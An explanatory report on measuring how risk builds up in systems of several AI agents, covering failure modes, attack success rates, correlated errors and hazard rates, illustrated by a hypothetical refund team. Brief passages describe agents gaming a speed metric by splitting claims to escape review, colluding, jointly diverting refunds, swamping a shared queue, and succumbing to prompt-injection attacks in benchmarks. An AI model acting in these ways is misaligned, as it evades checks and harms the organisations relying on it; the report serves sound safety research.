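# Measuring how risk accumulates in systems of several AI agents

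## What does it mean to measure the risk of a group of AI agents?

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by planning and by using tools such as a web browser, a customer database or a payment service. Businesses have begun to deploy agents together, so that one agent's output becomes another's input, which makes safety harder to measure. Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that developers build and test AI systems in isolation even though the systems will soon interact. In a group, harm can build up over many messages and repeated attempts. Measuring a group's risk therefore means estimating how often the whole system causes harm, and how large that harm is, over a given number of occasions.

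### A refund team

Suppose a retailer lets three agents handle refund requests. The intake agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order and writes a summary. The risk checker compares that summary with the refund rules and approves or rejects the request. The payment agent sends the money.

These three form a multi-agent system, meaning two or more agents that exchange messages, share tools or memory, or act on the same environment. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by how the agents interact, regardless of the number of models. Three copies of one model count as a multi-agent system if they act as separate participants whose outputs can affect one another. An agent that queries its model three times and keeps the best answer is still a single agent.

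A step is one action or message by one agent, such as the intake agent's database lookup. An episode is one complete run of a task, here the handling of a refund request from arrival to payment or refusal. The trace is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and decisions in an episode. If the team pays $900 on a $90 claim, the trace should show whether the intake agent misread the receipt or the payment agent entered the wrong amount.

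Exposure is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, and analysts may count it in steps, attempts, episodes or agents. The unit matters because an error rate that sounds low per claim can still mean errors every week. If a team wrongly pays one claim in 1,000, a retailer with 5,000 claims a week should expect five wrong payments a week. Hazard is the probability that an event happens at a given step if it has not happened before. Risk assessors often use the word differently. The glossary of *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), for example, defines a hazard as a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability of a model.

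### Who talks to whom

The topology of a multi-agent system is the pattern of which agents send information to which others. The refund team is a pipeline, in which each agent hands its work to the next. A mistake at intake can reach both later agents, and neither sees the customer's original message unless the designers set up the system to pass it along.

In a hub with workers, a central agent (the orchestrator) splits the task, assigns the pieces to specialists and assembles the results. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, warns that the orchestrator's weaknesses limit the whole system because the workers generally cannot see the full task.

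In an all-to-all topology, every agent can message every other, so ten agents have 45 links between them, compared with nine in a pipeline. Rings and trees also appear in the research literature. In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, a conceptual paper without experiments, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) expect dense connections to speed up both coordination and the spread of errors. They expect sparse connections to slow the spread of errors but make it harder for the group to correct itself.

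### Safe agents in an unsafe team

The central claim of the Gradient Institute report is that individually safe agents can be unsafe as a group. Reid and colleagues limit this claim to "governed settings", where one organisation controls how every agent is configured and deployed. They identify six ways in which interaction between agents can cause failure in these settings, even with no attacker or rival company involved. The right-hand column applies each to the refund team.

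| Failure mode | Mechanism | A possible case in the refund team |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | One agent makes an unexpected error and the others build on it | The intake agent reads $90.00 as $9,000, and both later agents accept the figure |
| Inter-agent communication failure | A message changes meaning between sender and receiver | "Return confirmed" means that the customer confirmed the request; the checker takes it to mean that the goods have arrived |
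| Monoculture collapse | Agents with similar models share a blind spot | A forged receipt that fools the intake agent also fools the checker |
| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce one another's errors instead of evaluating them | The checker questions a claim, then gives way when the intake agent restates it confidently |
| Deficient theory of mind | One agent misjudges what another knows or will do | The intake agent omits a fraud warning on the assumption that the checker can see it |
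| Mixed motive dynamics | Agents pursue individual targets at the group's expense | The intake agent, scored on speed, splits a large claim into small ones that escape review |

The report illustrates these mechanisms mostly with invented scenarios, which show that they are plausible but not how common they are. Reid and colleagues also concede that several agents can reduce errors, for instance by voting or averaging their answers. Yang and colleagues find that the same architecture may raise or lower risk depending on the models, the roles and the property that needs protection. The claim is therefore only that knowing each member is safe is not enough to determine whether the group is safe.

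Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a goal but cannot align their actions. In one of their simulations, two models had to make way for an emergency vehicle. The researchers had trained one on American driving conventions, which call for yielding to the right, and the other on Indian conventions, which led it to yield to the left. Each model followed its own convention, and the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 trials, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the specialised training.

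Conflict occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome even though another would have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. An intake agent rewarded for satisfied customers and a checker rewarded for low payouts might argue over a valid claim until the deadline passes, which serves neither. Collusion is cooperation that the designers did not want, as when pricing algorithms in a market keep prices high together. The refund team is vulnerable to something similar, since the checker is useful only while it judges the intake agent's work independently. A simple error cascade fits none of the three types, because it can happen whatever the agents' goals are. Hammond and colleagues treat failures of competence separately, among the risk factors that can affect any group.

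### From a failure to a risk

A failure mode describes what could go wrong. Measuring its risk also requires the probability of harm and its severity, or how large the loss would be. The EU's AI Act defines risk by the same two quantities, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page.

The simplest way to combine probability and severity is to multiply them. Suppose the refund team has a 1% chance per episode of overpaying by $40, and a 0.01% chance of sending $50,000 to a fraudster. The overpayments cost an average of 40 cents per episode and the fraud costs $5, although the fraud is a hundred times rarer. Counting only bad episodes would wrongly rank the overpayments as the greater risk. The Gradient Institute report deliberately leaves out severity because severity depends on the deployment, so its methods estimate only the probability.

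### What attack success rate records

Much of the published evidence comes as an attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the fraction of attacks judged to have elicited undesirable behaviour. Testers assemble a set of harmful requests, often disguise or reword them, and send them to the system. A judge then marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. The judge may be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model. If 12 of 50 attacks succeed, the rate is 24%.

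That figure depends on which requests the testers chose, what the attacker was allowed to do, how strict the judge was, and how the testers combined repeated attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two rates can be used to compare safety when they measure comparable quantities and do so accurately. They liken comparing mismatched rates to judging a new medical treatment by its two-year survival rate and the old one by its three-year rate.

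Risk is especially hard to measure when requests are repeated. Suppose testers send 50 requests to an agent three times, and ten succeed in each run. The average success rate is 20%, but the share of requests that succeed at least once could be anywhere from 20%, if the same ten succeed each time, to 60%, if a different ten do. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports both kinds of rate for three runs of the same 50 requests. Both showed a large loss of safety, but the size of the loss depended on which rate was used.

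A success rate also leaves out severity. *Data Agents Under Attack* (2026), a study of agents that analyse databases, measures damage on graded scales but counts an attack as a success once it passes a threshold. An attack meant to waste resources succeeds if it uses more than five times the tokens (the units of text a model processes) or the time of a normal request, so a sixfold increase counts the same as a sixtyfold one. *MPIB* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that plant instructions in the text a medical model reads, reports moderate-or-worse outcomes separately from high-severity harm. When the instructions arrived indirectly, through material supplied to the model, many models had high success rates made up largely of moderate problems with framing, citation or formatting, so the success rate alone overstated the danger to patients.

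With several agents, testers must also decide what counts as one attack and at what point it has succeeded. Suppose a fraudster submits 100 forged claims, the intake agent accepts 60 of them and the checker lets 15 through to payment. The attack success rate is 60% for the intake agent and 15% for the complete run. Yang and colleagues found that this was the most common metric in their review, but the 13 evaluation works that computed it, out of 44, used different units and success conditions. They recommend labelling each rate as per agent, per message or per run. Even a well-labelled rate covers only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out honest claims that the intake agent misreads. It also doesn't account for how many claims the team will process in a year.

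### Building up from the parts, or testing the whole

One way to estimate the risk of a whole group is to measure its parts and calculate the group's risk from the results. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study's engineers used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of component failures that could produce it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault through the safeguards that might stop it. By assigning a probability to each branch, they could calculate the probability of the accident. The method uses cheap tests on single components and shows which components contribute most to the risk.

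Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, applied this reasoning to three language models that extract hazard statements from chemical safety pages and decide by majority vote. They gave each model nine substances, ten times each. On substances with several hazard statements, the best model never failed, the second failed in 7 of 69 runs and the third in 30 of 70. If the two weaker models failed independently, they would fail together in about 4% of runs (0.10 × 0.43), and the calculation counts each joint failure as outvoting the best model. After allowing for faults in the voting step and for the expected mix of substances, the researchers put the team's failure probability between 3.6% and 6.2%. An estimate from the actual votes in the same runs gave 1.2% to 5.0%, so the calculation was roughly right but somewhat pessimistic. It was also useful to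 a designer because it showed that voting protected against the weakest model without clearly beating the strongest, whose failure probability alone was estimated at 0.05% to 3.6%.

The test covered only nine substances, and one vote was wrong. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the system required the other two to agree, but one of them had omitted a statement. The calculation did not include this fallback. Jackson and colleagues see this as the general difficulty with the method, which assumes that analysts can list in advance the ways a system might fail. That assumption suits a reactor better than a language model in an open-ended environment, where errors can look like correct output.

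Advocates of the other approach hold that the whole system must be tested, because safety properties often do not compose. Bisconti and colleagues call existing safeguards "pointwise" because they govern how one model responds to one input. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a short proof that two agents may together be able to reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. Suppose the intake agent can change the bank account on a customer's record but cannot send money, and the payment agent can send money only to the account on record. Together they can divert a refund to a stranger, which neither could do alone. Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is familiar from logic and computer security. The proof shows that such combinations are possible, but not how often they cause harm.

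Tests of whole systems are still rare. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson says that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. Such tests also need a suitable comparison to show that interaction between the agents caused a failure. Yang and colleagues identified 21 evaluations of attacks that would also make sense against a single agent, but only six of those evaluations ran the single-agent version. Results also go out of date quickly because, as Reid and colleagues note, a new model version can change the behaviour of the entire system.

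The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Spera's framework can itself calculate whether a group can reach a forbidden outcome if someone supplies a complete list of the agents' capabilities and the ways they combine. That list might be short for the refund team. Nobody yet knows how to complete it for agents that can access the web and freely write their own code, so the case for testing the whole system is stronger for those agents.

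## How do the risks of single steps combine?

Calculating a group's risk from its parts starts with the chance that each step goes wrong. In the simplest case every step fails with the same probability, p, and the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the odds at any other. Each step then succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n steps in a row all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

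1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose each step of a refund episode succeeds 99% of the time. A 10-step episode then runs without an error about 90% of the time, a 50-step episode about 61%, and a 100-step episode about 37%. For 90% of 100-step episodes to run without an error, the failure rate per step would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

### When steps depend on one another

Agents rarely satisfy the independence assumption, since each step works from the output of earlier ones. The chain rule of probability allows for this. Let h₁ be the probability that the first step fails, h₂ the probability that the second fails if the first succeeded, h₃ the probability that the third fails if the first two succeeded, and so on. The probability that every step succeeds is

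(1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₙ).

These h values are hazards, and they may rise or fall over a run. The product is exact even when the steps depend strongly on one another. If the hazard is constant, the product reduces to the formula for independent steps.

Multiplying the steps' overall success rates instead can give the wrong answer. Suppose the intake agent misreads 10 claims out of 100, and the risk checker makes the wrong decision on only those same 10. Each agent succeeds on 90% of claims, so multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.9, or 81% of claims processed without an error. The true figure is 90%, because the checker never fails on a claim that the intake agent read correctly, which means its hazard is zero even though its overall failure rate is 10%.

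Confidence scores have the same weakness. Some designers ask an agent to state its confidence at each step, then multiply the scores to predict whether the whole run will succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that this prediction can be wrong even when the scores are perfectly calibrated, meaning that steps with a stated confidence of 90%, for example, succeed 90% of the time. In their example, the success of two steps depends on the same toss of a fair coin, so a confidence of 50% is accurate for each step and the product is 25%. With these same scores, the run succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails.

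Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent has to find and move objects. An agent based on the model Qwen3.5-9B played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. A planner built into the simulation calculated the remaining distance to the goal, and the researchers marked a step as correct if it did not increase that distance. Multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted that 49.0% of runs would still be error-free at step 20, but 62.2% were. At step 50, the prediction was 13.9% and the measured share was 27.4%. Errors clustered in the same runs, which left more of the others error-free. This gap arose even though the correlation between a step's success and an error-free record up to that point was only 0.079.

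Dependence of this kind makes the multiplied figure too pessimistic, but overconfidence can outweigh it. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, a model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Its stated confidence differed from its real accuracy by 16 to 20 percentage points on single questions, and the multiplied scores were off by 36 to 53 points on whole chains. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, they attributed 0.468 of the discrepancy to overconfidence at single steps and 0.048 to dependence. If the multiplied scores overestimate success, a designer should therefore check the single-step scores first.

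All of these products also treat a failed step as final, but agents can sometimes repair their mistakes. After the household agent's first error, the planner's remaining route returned to its earlier length in about 60% of the affected episodes. Only 10% of the affected episodes succeeded, because the repairs used up the limited number of steps. Treating an error as fatal was therefore nearly right in that test, but it would overstate the risk for an agent with time to try again.

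### Limits that hold under any dependence

Analysts seldom know how failures at different steps depend on one another, but they can still put limits on the combined risk. The chance that at least one step fails is at least the chance of failure at the riskiest step and at most the sum of all the step risks. The sum is an upper limit because it counts a run once for every step that fails in it, so a run with several failures is counted several times.

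Suppose the three refund agents fail on 1%, 2% and 3% of claims. Then the share of claims on which at least one agent fails is between 3% and 6%. It is 3% if the first two agents fail only on claims where the third also fails, and 6% if no two agents fail on the same claim. If the agents fail independently, it is about 5.9%, close to the top of the range.

The range widens quickly as runs grow longer. For 100 steps that each carry a 1% risk, the total risk can be anywhere from 1% to 100%, and it is 63% if the steps are independent. The upper limit is still useful when the risk of each step is very small. If each of 100 steps fails once in 100,000 runs, the total risk cannot exceed 0.1%, and a designer who can accept that doesn't need to know how the failures depend on each other.

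Assuming independence can, however, greatly understate the chance that every agent fails at once. In the refund team, this chance could be anywhere from zero to 1%, the smallest of the three risks. The upper limit is more than 1,600 times the 0.0006% that independence gives. Assuming independence is therefore fairly cautious when a single failure does the damage, but it can be badly wrong when the agents are supposed to back one another up.

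### Twenty agents with the same failure rate

Suppose that twenty agents each fail with probability 1%. In one system their failures are independent, and in the other they fail only together.

| Measure | Independent failures | Failures only together |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one agent fails | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all twenty fail | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | 1% |
| Expected number of failures | 0.2 | 0.2 |
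| Average number of failures when any occur | 1.1 | 20 |

Which system is safer depends on what causes harm. If every agent holds the password to the customer database and one leak exposes it, the agents that fail together are safer, because a leak is 18 times less likely. If the twenty agents vote on whether to pay a large claim, the independent agents are far safer, because a wrong decision requires eleven failures. If each agent pays its own claims, the average loss is the same in both systems, although a retailer may cope better with an occasional wrong payment than with twenty on one day. The average failure rate per agent is 1% in both systems, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

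### Common-cause failure

Engineers have long faced this problem with backup equipment. Two pressure sensors protect a plant better than one, unless the same blocked pipe disables both. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, a set of teaching slides by Rausand and Lundteigen of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes such events as multiple failures due to a shared cause. The slides distinguish the root cause, which starts the failure, from the coupling factor, the common property that makes several components vulnerable to it. If a forged receipt fools both the intake agent and the checker because they use the same model, the forgery is the root cause and the model is the coupling factor. Shared prompts, tools and documents can also be coupling factors.

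A cascade, in which one agent's error leads to another's, is a different kind of dependence from a common cause. Anderson makes a similar distinction between two ways that many copies of an agent might start to misbehave together. Bad ideas may spread from agent to agent, or a feature of a shared environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website, may trigger the same misbehaviour in all of them. Only the shared environment is a common cause in the engineering sense.

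The beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975, is the usual way to quantify common causes. It splits each component's failures into independent ones and ones with a shared cause, and β is the fraction with a shared cause. Suppose two checkers each wrongly approve 1% of forged claims, and the team pays only if both approve. If their failures are independent, 0.01% of forgeries get through. If β is 10%, a shared cause fools both checkers on 0.1% of forgeries, and each fails separately on 0.9%. The combined rate is then about 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%), or 0.108%, which is about eleven times the independent rate. A third checker would remove nearly all of the 0.008% that comes from separate failures but none of the 0.1%, because the shared cause would fool it too.

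In the model, a shared cause disables every component at once, but a real forgery might fool only two checkers out of three. Choosing β is also partly guesswork. A checklist of 37 questions in the safety standard IEC 61508 gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the equipment. Rausand and Lundteigen note that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary and that the standard doesn't explain them.

Tunctürk and colleagues adapted the beta-factor model to their three-model vote on chemical hazards. They had not measured the fraction of failures the models shared, so they tried values from zero to 100%. Across that range, the upper end of the estimated failure probability for the three models together rose only from 6.2% to 7.2%. The increase was small because their version caps the shared part at the failure rate of the best model, which almost never failed. The mechanism that counted the votes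 mattered more. If it failed 5% of the time, the three models together would have a failure probability between 8.3% and 10.8%, similar to the 8.2% to 12.6% estimated for the middle-performing model alone.

When the voters are repeated samples from one agent, shared failures keep the error rate above a floor, however many votes are taken. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives this floor for the case in which a common shock makes all the samples succeed or fail together. It equals the failure rate multiplied by the correlation between samples. In an illustrative example, a bookkeeping entry that goes wrong 5.5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.12, has a floor of about 0.7%. Other patterns of dependence with the same failure rate and correlation could leave an error rate as high as 3.1%.

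### How often models make the same mistakes

Software engineers once hoped that separate teams writing the same program would make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that Knight and Leveson tested this and found that independently written versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. People with similar training made similar mistakes in the same hard parts of the program. Since 2025, researchers have run much the same test on language models by giving many of them the same questions and checking whether they get the same ones wrong. A correlation of 0 between two models' errors means that one model's errors don't help predict the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that both fail on exactly the same questions.

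Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A formula from survey statistics, k / (1 + (k − 1)r), converts k voters with average correlation r into an equivalent number of independent voters. By this formula, the nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. At the same correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to no more than about 2.6 independent ones.

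All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% in a simulation with independent judges. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time. Question difficulty, which can cause all the judges to err together, accounted for only 6.8% of the shortfall when Kohli grouped the items by how much human annotators had disagreed about them. The answer counted as correct was the majority view of 100 people, so some of the models' shared "errors" may be defensible minority readings.

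For rare failures, β in the engineers' model roughly equals the correlation between two components. A correlation of 0.391 is about four times the highest β on the IEC checklist. The comparison is loose because Kohli's judges were wrong about a third of the time, so their failures were not rare, but it suggests that β values suited to industrial sensors would be too low for language models.

Forecasting tests have found even stronger correlations. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.679 between agents using the same model and 0.396 between agents using different ones. Ten agents using the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent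 forecasters. Their market was right 67.6% of the time, no better than a single agent, which was right 70.2% of the time.

Models also often give the same wrong answer, which harms a majority vote more than scattered errors do. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

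### What pairwise correlation misses

These correlations compare models two at a time, so they cannot determine how often a whole group fails together. Suppose three agents each fail on half of all tasks, and the failures of any two agents are uncorrelated. If all three are fully independent, they fail together on one task in eight. But if every task has either exactly one failure or three, all three fail together on one task in four, even though each agent's failure rate and the pairwise correlations are the same. If every task has either no failures or exactly two, all three never fail together.

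Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a gap of this kind in real models. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers the same 330 mathematics problems, and on 17 problems (5.2%) every model was wrong. Statistical models fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that this would happen on only 2.1% to 2.3% of problems. Seventeen cases are few, but the 95% confidence interval, from 3.0% to 8.1%, lies above the predictions.

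The all-wrong rate also limits how well a group of models can score. A majority vote cannot find the right answer if no model has given it, and neither can a router, a program that chooses one model for each question. With an all-wrong rate of 5.2%, no such method can score above 94.8%. Chen therefore recommends measuring the rate on a set of questions with known answers before paying for several models. A retailer with several fraud checkers would likewise need to know how many forgeries get past all of them.

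Questions with known answers are often unavailable once a system is in use. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) proposes a partial remedy based on pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as the claim that 61 is below 72 and the claim that it is above 72. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing which claim is true. Suppose two models accept the same false claim in 10 pairs out of 100, and in six of those pairs they also accept the true one. The check then shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%. It misses the other four pairs, in which both models are wrong but consistent. In tests on the models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of shared errors after the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to answer yes.

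### Mixing models from different companies

One defence is to use different models for different roles. Anderson recommends always monitoring an agent with a different model, ideally from another family. The evidence suggests that this lowers the correlation but may do little for safety if the replacement is less accurate.

The reason lies in the formula for two models with error rates p₁ and p₂ and correlation r. They are both wrong with probability

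p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two checkers from the same family each have an error rate of 5%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. Both are wrong on about 2.2% of claims. Replacing one with a checker from another family that has an error rate of 10% raises this figure to 2.5%, even though the correlation falls to 0.3. If the errors of this second pair were independent, the figure would be 0.5%. It cannot exceed 5%, the error rate of the better checker.

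Gorbett and colleagues saw this pattern across 15 models with publicly available weights. They used simple classifiers to read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. However, Chen found that a varied group beat repeated samples from one model when the two were matched in quality.

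A company's name is a poor guide to how a model fails. In Chen's smaller test of 15 models on a mix of subjects, the average correlation was 0.528 within a family and 0.459 between families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of simulated financial markets, reports that two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that counting providers or model families may overstate diversity. It recommends estimating how models are related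 from their behaviour and checking those estimates against actual failures.

Most of these tests had models answer questions or make forecasts, and far less is known about agents carrying out tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents with the same underlying model or tools may fail together, but says the evidence from deployed systems is limited. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a three-agent system in which agents made errors together 3.53 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. But those agents were older kinds of machine-learning program, and the experiment did not test the effect of sharing a model.

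### Agents that make the same choice

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) contains some of the clearest examples with working agents. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents based on the same model started building a computer game at the same time. Each could create a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and give it any name. Eighteen of them chose the name "mvp-game-loop".

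In another experiment, agents wrote short stories with no guidance on subject matter, and several in different runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, more than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that simulates light to draw images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents could talk to one another, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

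Agents can make matching choices without influencing each other. If each agent had a 60% chance of choosing "mvp-game-loop" when working alone, we would expect 18 out of 30 independent agents to choose it. Running a single agent many times from the same starting point would therefore be an easy way to look for this kind of risk, though it would not show what happens when the choices conflict.

Anthropic's job-queue experiment shows how severe such a collision can be. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. One agent doing this might have gained an advantage, but together they overwhelmed the queue. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum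 where agents could agree on rules might help, depending on their instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

These are selected examples from experiments with Anthropic's own models, so they do not give a failure rate for other systems. Anthropic expects agents outside such experiments to vary more in their behavior, because they will have different backgrounds and contexts and presumably will not all be Claude models. It still expects agents in the same situation to act much more alike than people would.

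## How does risk grow as agents make more attempts?

Agents often retry tasks they fail, and each new attempt can cause harm. Suppose the retailer's payment agent retries refunds that the bank rejects. In 1,000 episodes, its first attempt pays the wrong person in 10, succeeds in 600 and is rejected in 390. It retries those 390 and pays the wrong person in 8. The hazard, which is the probability of a wrong payment among the episodes that reach a given attempt, roughly doubles from 1% to 2.1%. It rises even though there are fewer wrong payments, because far fewer episodes reach the second attempt. The cumulative incidence, which is the probability that a wrong payment has happened by a given attempt, is 1.8% after two attempts (18 of 1,000).

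Most episodes have a limit on attempts, and an episode that reaches the limit without harm might have gone wrong later. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) studied agents that could end a run by claiming a reward too early, and treated any run with no claim by step 20 as censored. A censored run counts towards the hazard at each of its 20 steps but gives no information about later steps. Counting it as permanently safe would make longer runs look safer than they are.

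### The half-life account

The simplest assumption is that the hazard is constant. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that this roughly describes how agents fail on longer tasks. Ord used data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software tasks and measures how long human experts take on the same tasks. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the task length (in human working time) at which its fitted curve puts an agent's success rate at 50%.

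If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This is the formula for independent steps, with minutes in place of steps. It also predicts that the 80% horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

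METR estimated a 50% horizon of 59 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Under the half-life account, this implied an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

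### Do the 2026 data still fit?

Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a new analysis of METR's data used a Weibull curve. In this curve, the success rate on a task of length t is exp(−(t/c)ᵏ), where c sets the time scale and k sets how the hazard changes during the task. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every model had a k below 1, mostly around 0.6, and k was about 0.37 for humans.

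The difference is large for tasks far from the 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon would complete 25% of four-hour tasks under a constant hazard and 35% with a k of 0.6. But with that k, it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 6 seconds or less, compared with 1 minute 44 seconds under a constant hazard. METR's own type of curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord therefore regards the 99% horizon, which matters for much useful work, as deeply uncertain.

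Even the apparent fall in hazard may be a statistical illusion. If half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure per minute and the other half carry 1%, the average hazard in the first minute is 5.5%. By the 31st minute, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so the average hazard among the remaining attempts is about 1.5%, although no task has become safer. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

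An agent's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tested on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third. A 50% success rate across tasks therefore does not mean that a second try at the same task has a 50% chance of working.

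Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a curve of success against task length cannot show how the hazard changes within a task. If a Weibull curve fitted across many tasks has a k of 0.6, the k within each task could be 0.6 or any higher number, so the hazard could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same tasks also help show whether the hazard is constant during a task. If it is, and the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, an agent is as likely to succeed twice at a 30-minute task as once at a one-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, two successes at 30 minutes are as likely as one success at some length below an hour. Zhao's median estimate of that length is about 43 minutes for the strongest models in METR's newer data, which suggests a rising hazard. Nine of the ten models showed this clearly in the main analysis, but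 none did when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with human workers.

This reading also requires the early part of a long task to be as hard as a short task. Zhao tested this on chains of simple arithmetic, where each step uses the previous answer. Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the chain continued to 96.

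Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task. These were arithmetic problems without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. The results still show that a step's hazard can depend on the length of the whole job, so an error rate measured in short test episodes may underestimate the rate in long ones.

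A minute of human working time also doesn't represent the same amount of exposure in short and long tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that a constant hazard per human minute cannot describe both ranges.

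The newest models are even harder to place on such a curve. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes the abilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. The half-life remains a usable rule of thumb near an agent's 50% horizon but is a poor basis for estimating rare failures.

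### When earlier actions raise the hazard

All of these studies count failures to finish a task, many of which do no damage. Harm can follow a different pattern, because an agent's own actions may increase the harm it is able to do later. For example, an intake agent can leak customers' bank details only after it has opened the file that contains them.

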